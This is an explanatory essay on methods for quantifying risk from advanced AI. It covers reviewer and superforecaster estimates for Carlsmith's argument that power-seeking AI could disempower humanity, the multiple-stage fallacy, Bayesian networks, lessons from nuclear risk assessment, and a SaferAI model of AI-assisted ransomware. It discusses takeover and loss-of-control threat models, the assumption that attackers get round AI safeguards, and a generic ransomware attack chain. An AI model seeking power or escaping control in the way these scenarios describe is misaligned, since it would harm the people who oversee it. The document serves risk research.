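### What the reviewers disagreed about

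Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) now collects twelve of these reviews. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports their final medians.

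| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Hard alignment | Major failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
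| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

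The table leaves out two reviewers whose main estimates don't fit its columns. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, merged several steps and gave a total above 77%. An anonymous computer scientist gave mostly upper and lower bounds, with a total below 0.001%.

Wallace and the software engineer both arrive at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but expects serious trouble if they are. The engineer is almost sure they will be feasible but thinks people will probably prevent major failures. If somebody builds such systems, Wallace's estimate should rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%. Ben and Chloe differ in the same way, and here the difference is visible in the table.

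The superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith is also easy to locate. They were more pessimistic than he was about the first half of the argument, giving a 42% chance that APS systems are feasible, attractive to build and hard to align, against his 21%. For the remaining steps, their medians multiply to 0.5% and his estimates to 25%. Convincing them that alignment is difficult would do little to close the gap, because the dispute is mostly about whether people would contain the failures of misaligned systems.

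Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree partly about values. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith, who regards this as largely a question of ethics, gave 95%. A reader who shares his values can substitute his 95% and keep the rest of the superforecasters' forecast.

The same table shows why Kokotajlo and Garfinkel differ. Multiplying Kokotajlo's six figures gives about 44%, roughly 107 times Garfinkel's result. Their figures differ by a factor of 5 on whether alignment is hard, 3.2 on disempowerment, 2.6 on feasibility, and another 2.6 on the other three steps combined. To resolve the disagreement, they would do best to start with alignment, where the gap is largest.

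Thorstad, a philosopher, gave hard alignment a probability of only 0.1% and wanted a better argument that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power. Thorstad's later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to mathematical results that people cite for this idea. A critic can answer those challenges one by one, but couldn't do that if given only Thorstad's overall estimate of 0.00002%.

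The probability given to each step is still a holistic judgment, though. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reviews but changed his mind only a little, because most of their written arguments didn't persuade him. He suspects that good forecasters' advantage may lie in how much weight they give each consideration, which their explanations may not show.

Loose wording also makes the estimates hard to interpret. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy told reviewers that the claims were imprecise and that rough probabilities would do. In later online arguments about Carlsmith's 80% for "strong incentives", people couldn't agree whether spending of $1 billion a year would count. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises as narrower claims, for example that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. Looking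 for evidence of that is easier than testing the whole argument.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some reviewers thought that breaking catastrophe into steps had lowered Carlsmith's estimate. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a failed forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

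A low initial estimate may have been reasonable. Silver's more likely mistake was judging the later stages as if Trump were still the weak candidate of the previous summer, even though any candidate who had passed the first four would have been strong. Silver also treated a convention fight as a necessary stage, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

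Multiplication isn't the problem. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

but the person estimating has to supply the right conditional probabilities. Suppose that a disaster takes six steps, and that companies and governments are equally likely to turn out careless or careful. If they are careless, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Viewed separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying 50% by itself six times gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

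½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

because each step that happens is evidence of carelessness. The figures to multiply are 50%, 82%, 89% and then about 90% for each of the last three steps.

Leaving out a route to catastrophe also lowers the estimate, as it did for Ben. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 31% chance that APS systems are feasible and attractive to build but alignment is not especially hard. When he multiplies his steps together, he counts no risk from that case. If people still made a fatal mistake in one in ten such cases, the total would rise from 5.1% to 8.3%.

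### Soares and Carlsmith on the number of steps

Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about every step will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps, which is about 1.5% for Carlsmith's six-step argument and 12.5% for the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between them, and Soares worries that it comes mostly from the format.

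Carlsmith replies that some claims do depend on several separate things. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it makes sense to estimate the probability of each part and multiply. Choosing steps that match the argument's structure takes skill, and using only one or two can hide how much has to go wrong. He accepts that his figure is a lower bound but doubts that half of the risk comes from routes he left out.

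Carlsmith concedes more about conditioning. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, it may also be able to take over, so he had been considering raising his 40% estimate for disempowerment. Soares thinks few systems would be capable enough to do that much damage but too weak to kill everyone. Carlsmith also agrees that a common cause, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or widespread incompetence, could make several steps more likely at once.

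The published estimates suggest that the number of steps matters less than Soares fears. Carlsmith's three-step version multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% to get 4.6%, slightly less than the 5% he got with six steps. Under Soares's rule, it should have been eight times the six-step answer. This is weak evidence, since Carlsmith was used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his answers consistent. But Soares also tried both versions and got 77% with three steps and 69% with six. That difference is noticeable but small compared with the gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5% on the same six steps.

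So the format doesn't force anyone towards a low total, but it may still lower people's estimates. Kokotajlo raised the fallacy as a worry and gave a total of 65%, well above the 44% his steps imply. The superforecasters' total of 1% is also five times the product of their medians, but that comparison is less useful because medians don't multiply reliably. For the nine reviewers in the table who gave all six probabilities, the product of the medians is instead higher than the median of the products, at 9.6% compared with 3.5%.

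Good Judgment used a better check, asking each superforecaster whether the product of their probabilities for the steps differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. When the two differ, either a step or the direct estimate must be wrong, and the forecaster can look for the mistake.

### Starting from survival

Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats disaster as the outcome that requires every condition to hold. One could instead treat survival that way, and say that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival, though Soares offers these numbers as an illustration, not as his own estimates. Lifland had a related concern that people become too optimistic when they ask how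 to avoid catastrophe instead of how to reach lasting safety.

Carlsmith answers that people might survive without all three. If they have a 30% chance of surviving when at least one is missing, their overall chance of survival is 22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5%, or about 46%. The survival version therefore has the same weakness as the disaster version, and an auditor of either should ask what happens when a step fails.

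A similar problem arises in a philosophical model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which humanity has several layers of protection and dies only if all of them fail. Someone with no idea whether each of four layers would hold might give each a 50% chance and conclude that the risk is about 6%. Commenting on the model in *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that even someone who is completely undecided should put the risk higher than that, because of how the layers relate to each other.

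The dispute resumed when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger gave a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that people don't shut them down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they could then overpower humanity. The product is 2.6%. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by an alignment researcher, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

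Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and says that each figure assumes the earlier failures have already happened. Particular figures are still open to question. If ordinary training has failed to align AI, alignment is probably hard, so better methods should also be more likely to fail. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 60% doubles the total from 2.6% to 5.2%. Neither total includes the risk from people misusing AI, which the blogger separately put at 8%.

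Listing routes to disaster can inflate a risk estimate, just as listing obstacles can shrink it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that people may slightly overestimate the probability of each of many routes and then add the probabilities up. Ten routes at 10% each add up to 100%, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. People seldom write this calculation down. They more often say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which is harder to check than a written multiplication.

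### Froolow's distributions

Carlsmith used one number for each step. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, kept Carlsmith's steps but gave each a distribution based on the range of people's estimates, then combined them by simulation. He concluded that the best estimate of the risk was about 1.6% and that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. He called this "a very radical claim" for the contest he was entering, which had considered a range of 7% to 35%.

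The figure is low because one small factor is enough to make a product small. Most runs of the simulation therefore come out low, while a few very high ones raise the mean. Ben's simulation had a mean of 10% and a median of 5% for the same reason, and the gap between mean and median can be much larger with six uncertain steps.

Nine reviewers in the table gave all six probabilities, and the overall estimate from their answers depends heavily on the choice of average. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities together gives nine products, with a mean of 11%, a median of 3.5% and a geometric mean (the ninth root of all nine multiplied together) of 1.2%. Leaving out Thorstad raises the ordinary mean slightly, to 13%, but almost quadruples the geometric mean, to 4.7%. Thorstad's answer is extremely low, and one such answer can dominate a geometric mean. An ordinary mean is similarly sensitive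 to one very high answer.

Independence also affects the result. The average falls from 11% to 5.6% if a simulation takes the estimate for each step from a randomly chosen reviewer. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high estimates for almost every step, and mixing their answers with other people's breaks up those runs of high estimates. This might be an improvement if the two are simply pessimistic, but it discards their main insight if they have noticed a common cause that makes all the steps likelier.

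Suppose we are equally likely to live in a safe world, where the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, or a dangerous one, where it is 19.9%. The chance of catastrophe is then 10%, the ordinary mean. A government deciding how much to spend on a precaution that works equally well in both worlds should use that figure, despite Bates's slogan that "means are misleading". The geometric mean, 1.4%, isn't the chance of catastrophe in either world or overall.

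In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essay's forum version, one reader asked whether a geometric mean over possible worlds has any meaning. Another defended one version, the geometric mean of odds, as a good default for combining forecasts from equally knowledgeable people, but noted that the philosopher Toby Ord and others had objected. The defence is plausible when several people estimate the same quantity, but it doesn't apply to worlds that differ in how dangerous they are.

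Bates's advice to funders is more convincing than the 1.6%. He wants them to spend more on finding out whether our world is safe or dangerous. In the example, research that settled this would change the estimate from 10% to either 0.1% or 19.9%, and either answer should change what people do.

Critics also pointed out that the simulation varies the numbers but assumes the six steps are correct. If there is a 10% chance that the steps are a bad description of the problem, and the risk in that case is 20%, the total risk rises from 1.6% to 3.4%. Other structural changes can lower the estimate. In another analysis on the same forum, allowing researchers to solve alignment either before or after dangerous systems arrive cut the estimate by about a third.

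### Drawing the argument as a network

A chain of six steps needs only six probabilities because it follows a single path. Describing every way six yes-or-no questions could be related takes 63. A Bayesian network is a compromise between the two, a diagram with arrows from each factor to the things it directly affects and a table of probabilities for every factor. The example with careless or careful institutions is a small network that needs 13 numbers, one for the institutions and two for each step. The diagram can also show several routes to the same outcome. Engineers have long dealt with shared causes of failure in their risk models, and forecasters have built conditional trees around the questions most likely to change their minds.

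The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project is the most ambitious attempt to diagram the whole argument about AI risk. David Manheim introduced it in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) as a map of the main hypotheses and cruxes and how they relate. According to *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team started from an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, reviewed the literature, consulted experts, and then began turning the map into software that accepts probabilities.

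A map like this can show that two people disagree because of a question several steps back, which a list of six numbers would not show. But outsiders have to be able to change the map. Carlsmith's reviewers needed only a calculator, while MTAIR used a commercial program called Analytica. At the start of the project, anyone could view the MTAIR model for free, but editing all of it required an expensive licence.

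*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* rebuilds Carlsmith's six-step argument in Analytica with probability distributions, then adds considerations from outside it. People who discussed the model wanted it to give these considerations more weight, partly because financial markets didn't seem to expect transformative AI soon. That weight can matter more than any of the six steps. If Carlsmith's 5.1% and an outside estimate of 0.1% get equal weight, the result is 2.6%. If the outside estimate gets 90% of the weight, the result is 0.6%. Nobody can measure the right weight, so the model's last step is an important holistic judgment.

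Building such networks by hand is slow. The thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* proposes using language models to extract them from written arguments. The software first identifies the claims and the links between them, then adds probabilities only after a person has checked this structure. The thesis uses Carlsmith's report as a worked example, and its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* suggests that many other AI safety arguments have a similar structure that nobody has written out.

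The software does not reliably capture links that a writer leaves implicit. The chapter *Discussion* gives the example of a sentence claiming that current methods might achieve alignment, but that commercial pressure makes technical solutions insufficient. The software might record one claim about alignment and another about incentives without connecting them. Sometimes this happens because the writer never made clear whether one claim supports the other or is merely related to it. A reviewer can then use the failed extraction to work out what to ask the author.

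There is little evidence that any of this works. The chapter proposes tests, such as feeding the software circular or contradictory arguments, but leaves empirical validation to future work. It nevertheless says that early results suggest formal models do better than intuition. Extraction may also add assumptions. If an author writes that something is "likely" and the software enters 80%, a reviewer who disputes the 80% is disputing a number the author never gave.

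## Can risk assessment from nuclear engineering be applied to AI?

In the early 1970s, nuclear engineers also had to estimate the risk of a disaster with almost no past accidents to count. The United States was building dozens of large power reactors, and none had melted down. The government commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. A team under MIT professor Norman Rasmussen finished it in 1975. They broke possible accidents into chains of smaller failures, many of which had happened often enough to count.

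The team drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and emergency cooling then fails if both of its pumps fail or if it loses power. If each pump has a 5% chance of failing and the power supply has a 0.75% chance, the fault tree puts the chance of losing emergency cooling at 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.0075, or about 1%. The event tree multiplies this by the rate of pipe breaks, which gives one meltdown per 100,000 reactor-years.

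Rasmussen's team estimated the real figure at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. They said in the executive summary that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill a thousand people as meteorites were.

### What the regulator took back

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the regulator to use them more. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought their margins of error were "greatly understated".

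One weakness was the treatment of shared causes. Two pumps may fail together because they have the same faulty part, and the team had little data on how often this happens. In some cases they calculated the probability once as if the failures were independent and once as if they always happened together, then took the geometric mean. For the two pumps above, those extremes are 0.25% and 5%, and the geometric mean is 1.1%. The review group criticised this method as arbitrary. A shared cause disabled many safety systems at once in March 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks.

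In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. It kept the methods. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, so its ranking of dangers proved more useful than its overall risk figure.

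This history is a good argument for writing assumptions down. The reviewers could object to the geometric mean because the study disclosed it, and engineers later replaced it with methods based on records of parts failing together. By 1990 the regulator had reanalysed both of the reactors in the original study, along with three others. However, Rasmussen's team had not made their published assumptions easy to find, and the review group also complained that it was very hard to follow a calculation through the main report and its eleven appendices.

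### Where the comparison breaks down

Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps, valves and switches, and drawings that showed how the parts were connected. AI risk modellers mostly have neither. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that there is little historical data on AI, and that developers have no complete blueprint of how their own systems work. Training adjusts billions of numbers to fit data, and nobody designs the mechanisms that result. An engineer can see from a drawing that two pumps share a power cable and could fail together, but nobody can yet inspect an AI to learn whether two of its safeguards would.

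Many AI risks also involve people, who adapt to safety measures in a way that pumps and valves don't. Criminals, for example, change their methods when defences improve.

Nuclear regulators combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. For example, a reactor must be able to survive the rupture of its largest cooling pipe, however unlikely that is. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine the two approaches. They think AI is too opaque at present for developers to give strong guarantees, and want more research into systems whose safety can be proved. Until that research succeeds, decisions about AI will have to rely more heavily on probability estimates than decisions about reactors do, even though the estimates for AI are weaker.

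### Six steps to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts nuclear risk assessment to AI. Most of the team work at SaferAI, a research organisation. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The method has six steps:

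1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Existing lists for cybercrime give 560 combinations, most of them unrealistic or too similar to others.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help. This is the baseline.
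4. Choose indicators of what an AI can do. In practice these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could do particular benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation into a distribution of yearly damage.

One scenario concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands money. The baseline is

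10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The damage figure is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom. The ransom amount is an average across all victims, about 30% of whom pay around $550,000 each. The 6.4% comes from a chain of nine steps, all of which have to succeed.

| Step in the attack | Best guess | 90% range | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% | 60% |
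| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | 30% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 21% |
| Find valuable systems and backups | 85% | 70–95% | 18% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 12% |
| Gather sensitive files | 90% | 75–95% | 10% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% | 9.4% |
| Send the files out | 85% | 70–90% | 8.0% |
| Encrypt the company's data | 80% | 60–90% | 6.4% |

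This is a decomposition tree like Carlsmith's, but some of its inputs come from police statements, industry surveys and records of real attacks. Where those sources lack data, the modellers guess and usually give their reasons.

### Checking the $102 million

Murray and colleagues published the arithmetic behind their cyber study, so an outsider can test it. To get 10 gangs, they start with roughly 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. They assume that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remaining gangs break in through software flaws.

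The second 40% is easy to dispute. In the study's sources, the share of ransomware cases that involve stolen data ranges from 30% to 96%, partly because the sources count different things. The modellers chose about 40% as the most directly usable figure. If the right share is 90%, the estimated number of gangs and the estimated yearly damage both roughly double.

The estimate of 200 attempts a year combines three calculations. Staff time would allow about 150 attempts. Working from the number of successful attacks in the past gives 350, and working from the number of payouts a gang might need to stay motivated gives 400. But the last two assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, while the finished model uses 6.4%, which would raise them to about 550 and 625. Replacing 200 with 550 would raise the baseline to about $280 million.

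A cross-check in the study favours 200 attempts over 550. With 200 attempts, each gang collects about $2.1 million in ransom a year. If everyone in the business earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that the analytics company Chainalysis counted for 2024. With 550 attempts, the total would be about $1.7 billion, which is far too high. The check depends only on earnings per person, so it can't be used to tell whether there are 10 such gangs or 20, and the number of gangs is therefore the more doubtful input.

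### From a benchmark score to a successful attack

The fifth step relies most on judgment. In the ransomware scenario, each expert imagined that a certain task was the hardest an AI could reliably do, then estimated what the gangs would achieve with that AI. Each expert did this for ten quantities, with five tasks per quantity, and gave a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates. Everyone did the full set twice. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

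The cyber study acknowledges that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of these quantities. In the nuclear study, a better record of pump failures could correct a bad guess about pumps. Here there is no such record, and the best substitute would be experiments comparing attackers with and without AI. Murray and colleagues note that these are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial with a foreign intelligence service. Experiments also can't measure AI systems that don't exist yet, though the ability to cover such systems is a large part of the method's appeal.

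Some of the connections are also weak. The study uses Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, to predict how large a ransom victims will pay. The modellers reason that Cybench includes cryptography, and better encryption might put more pressure on victims. They admit that ransom size probably has little to do with either of their two benchmarks.

Higher scores may not settle the matter, because the experts disagreed about what keeps new criminals out of ransomware. Some expected AI to bring them in by doing the technical work for them. Others replied that the main barrier was getting accepted by established criminals, and that one group had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Even if an AI solved every puzzle in Cybench, we still wouldn't know which experts were right.

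The modellers also had to improvise a way to place an AI agent on the scale. The other benchmark, BountyBench, consists of real software flaws, and the modellers ranked 47 of them by difficulty with help from a language model. The best AI agent they knew of had found five, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113, which is close to the sum of the numbers from 1 to 14 (105), so the modellers treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. They call this procedure imperfect, and the agent had found only two of those 14 flaws, along with three much harder ones.

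The modellers also seem to have misapplied the rule. The human experts answered questions about only five of the flaws, so the modellers needed the hardest of those five that ranked no higher than 14th, counting up from the easiest. They chose one that the text ranks 13th. But their table of the flaws shown to experts ranks it 16th, in which case they should have used the next easiest, ranked 3rd. If the table is right, the human estimates for current AI describe a more capable system than the rule allows.

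### When the experts are language models

The nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

On the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, so the model's results for the other eight scenarios could be far too low, or the nine humans' estimates could be far too high.

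Using the language model's answers, the simulation for smaller companies gives a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion a year with the AI of October 2025, and $30 million to $2.9 billion with an AI that can do all the benchmark tasks. The most common result with the October 2025 AI is about $103 million, almost the same as the baseline. The two figures aren't comparable, because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so their similarity doesn't mean that AI adds nothing.

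In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, access to current AI appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a less interesting cause. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is

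(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

If the baseline estimate is 10 gangs and the range is 0 to 60, the mean is 16.7. If the language model keeps the best guess of 10 but gives a range of 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10. The expected damage then drops by 40%, and an auditor who compared only the best guesses would miss the change. The language model did tend to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

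The simulation avoids one problem with Bates's version of Carlsmith's argument. It draws all the inputs for a run from the same expert, so if that expert expects AI to help attackers at every stage, all the inputs reflect that view. It still leaves out some connections between inputs. For example, more gangs should take up ransomware if attacks succeed more often, but the model doesn't link the two.

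Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They hope publishing the figures will help experts find where they disagree, and the study is already detailed enough for that.

### Would a reviewer notice a wrong number?

An expert reviewed each baseline. Murray and colleagues tested one of these reviewers by planting errors in the ransomware model. They changed three of its twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. They raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85% and the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and lowered the chance of gathering sensitive files from 90% to 25%.

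The reviewer objected to all three, and the modellers concluded that the process works as planned. That conclusion is generous, because the test involved only one person, who knew to look for errors. The reviewer easily rejected the 25%, but found the 85% "probably a little high" and the 90% a little high too. Those last two changes together would have raised the chance of a successful attack from 6.4% to 14%. A reviewer who checks one step at a time can find each number only slightly wrong and not notice that the result has more than doubled.

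### Beyond cybercrime

The method has been thoroughly tested only on cyberattacks, though Murray and colleagues believe it would also work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Cyberattacks are the easiest of the four to model because they happen every day, so the baseline can draw on real cases. The modellers acknowledge that loss of control has no such baseline, since AI can't escape control in a world without AI. A model of it would therefore rely on the method's weakest step without the baseline, which is the best-supported one.

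Rare disasters are also difficult to account for, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, and people find it hard to allow for extreme events when they estimate an average. Murray and colleagues think this probably makes their totals too low when a few enormous losses account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such losses separately. This limitation is more serious for a risk such as human extinction, where the extreme event is the only outcome being assessed, than it is for ransomware.

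Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can get round any safeguards on the AI, and they don't estimate how defenders would respond. Both choices push the estimates up. They justify them by citing evidence that people can still bypass safeguards and that attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do. Anyone who disagrees with the first assumption can multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but there is no equally simple way to correct for better defences.

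### Bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues took a less precise approach in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, published in April 2025. Their framework also borrows from nuclear and aerospace engineering, but starts with the AI system. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and ask how each could lead to harm. Murray and colleagues call this systematic but warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

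For each scenario, assessors choose a band for severity, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and a band for likelihood. The bands cover orders of magnitude, and a matrix combines the two into one of ten risk levels. The framework's suggested way to estimate likelihood is to multiply three probabilities: that the AI has the capability, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. Assessors have to document the evidence and assumptions behind each band they choose, so a reviewer can dispute the choice even though no detailed calculation produced it.

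Even a band that covers a factor of ten implies more precision than the simulation supports. A figure such as $102 million looks more exact, but the simulated range for the same kind of attack, with the AI of 2025, runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200.

However, a band can hide a change. If better AI doubled the damage from $102 million to $204 million, the rating would stay the same because both figures fall between $100 million and $1 billion. The six-step method would show the increase and which quantity caused it. Bands are better for deciding which of many risks to examine first, while a detailed model is better for comparing the same risk before and after a new AI system comes out.

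### What the European code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves companies free to use either approach. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

For each risk, a company develops scenarios and uses them to model the risk. The modelling has to use methods that are at least state of the art and take account of evidence such as test results and incident data. The company then estimates both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between, and the company may express it as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The code's examples include a one-word rating such as "moderate". The company has to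 report the modelling results to the EU's AI Office and explain the modelling's uncertainties and its assumptions about how people will use the AI.

These rules require more than a bare number. A reader of the scenarios can object that an important one is missing, which nobody could do with Ana's 10%. But the code doesn't require a calculation that someone else could rerun, and a verbal rating is hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the real figures don't move, its makers know they have to look for a mistake. A prediction of a "significant" rise gives them no such signal.

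The code also lets each company decide how much risk it will accept, as long as it gives reasons. Aviation is stricter. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Such a limit would be hard to enforce while the estimates for a single type of ransomware attack vary by a factor of 200.

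## Which ways of questioning experts bring out their assumptions?

The weakest inputs to the ransomware model were experts' guesses about how much AI would help criminals. Better questioning would still produce guesses, but it can show a reviewer more than a final number. Ideally, it would show what each expert thought before hearing from the others and what evidence would change that expert's mind.

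### Asking twice

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed early in the Cold War, each expert answers privately and gives reasons. An organiser circulates a summary of the answers and reasons without naming who gave them, and everyone answers again, sometimes several times. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful expert to sway the rest. The ransomware study used a version of this method, so its nine experts gave every estimate twice.

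The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. Each expert first researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. The experts then compare and discuss their answers, partly to find out whether they understood the question in the same way. They don't have to agree, because each then makes a second private estimate and the organiser averages these.

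Suppose five experts estimate how many gangs carry out a certain kind of attack, and first answer 10, 12, 15, 100 and 120. The experts then discuss their answers and find that the last two were counting individual criminals. Their second answers are 12, 12, 15, 15 and 20, which average about 15. A reviewer who sees only the 15 won't know that the question was ambiguous. If the organiser publishes both rounds and the experts' reasons, the reviewer can see why the average fell from 51 and spot any experts who moved towards the group without giving a reason.

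### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

An ordinary average weights every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't.

For each seed question, an expert gives a median, a lower value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and an upper value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times over 20 questions.

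An expert whose bins contain 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets a calibration score of 0.62, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. An expert whose ranges are far too narrow might get 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a score of 0.00014. The organiser multiplies calibration by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and usually ignores anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. The second score seldom varies by more than a factor of a few, so it can't make up for the overconfident expert's poor calibration.

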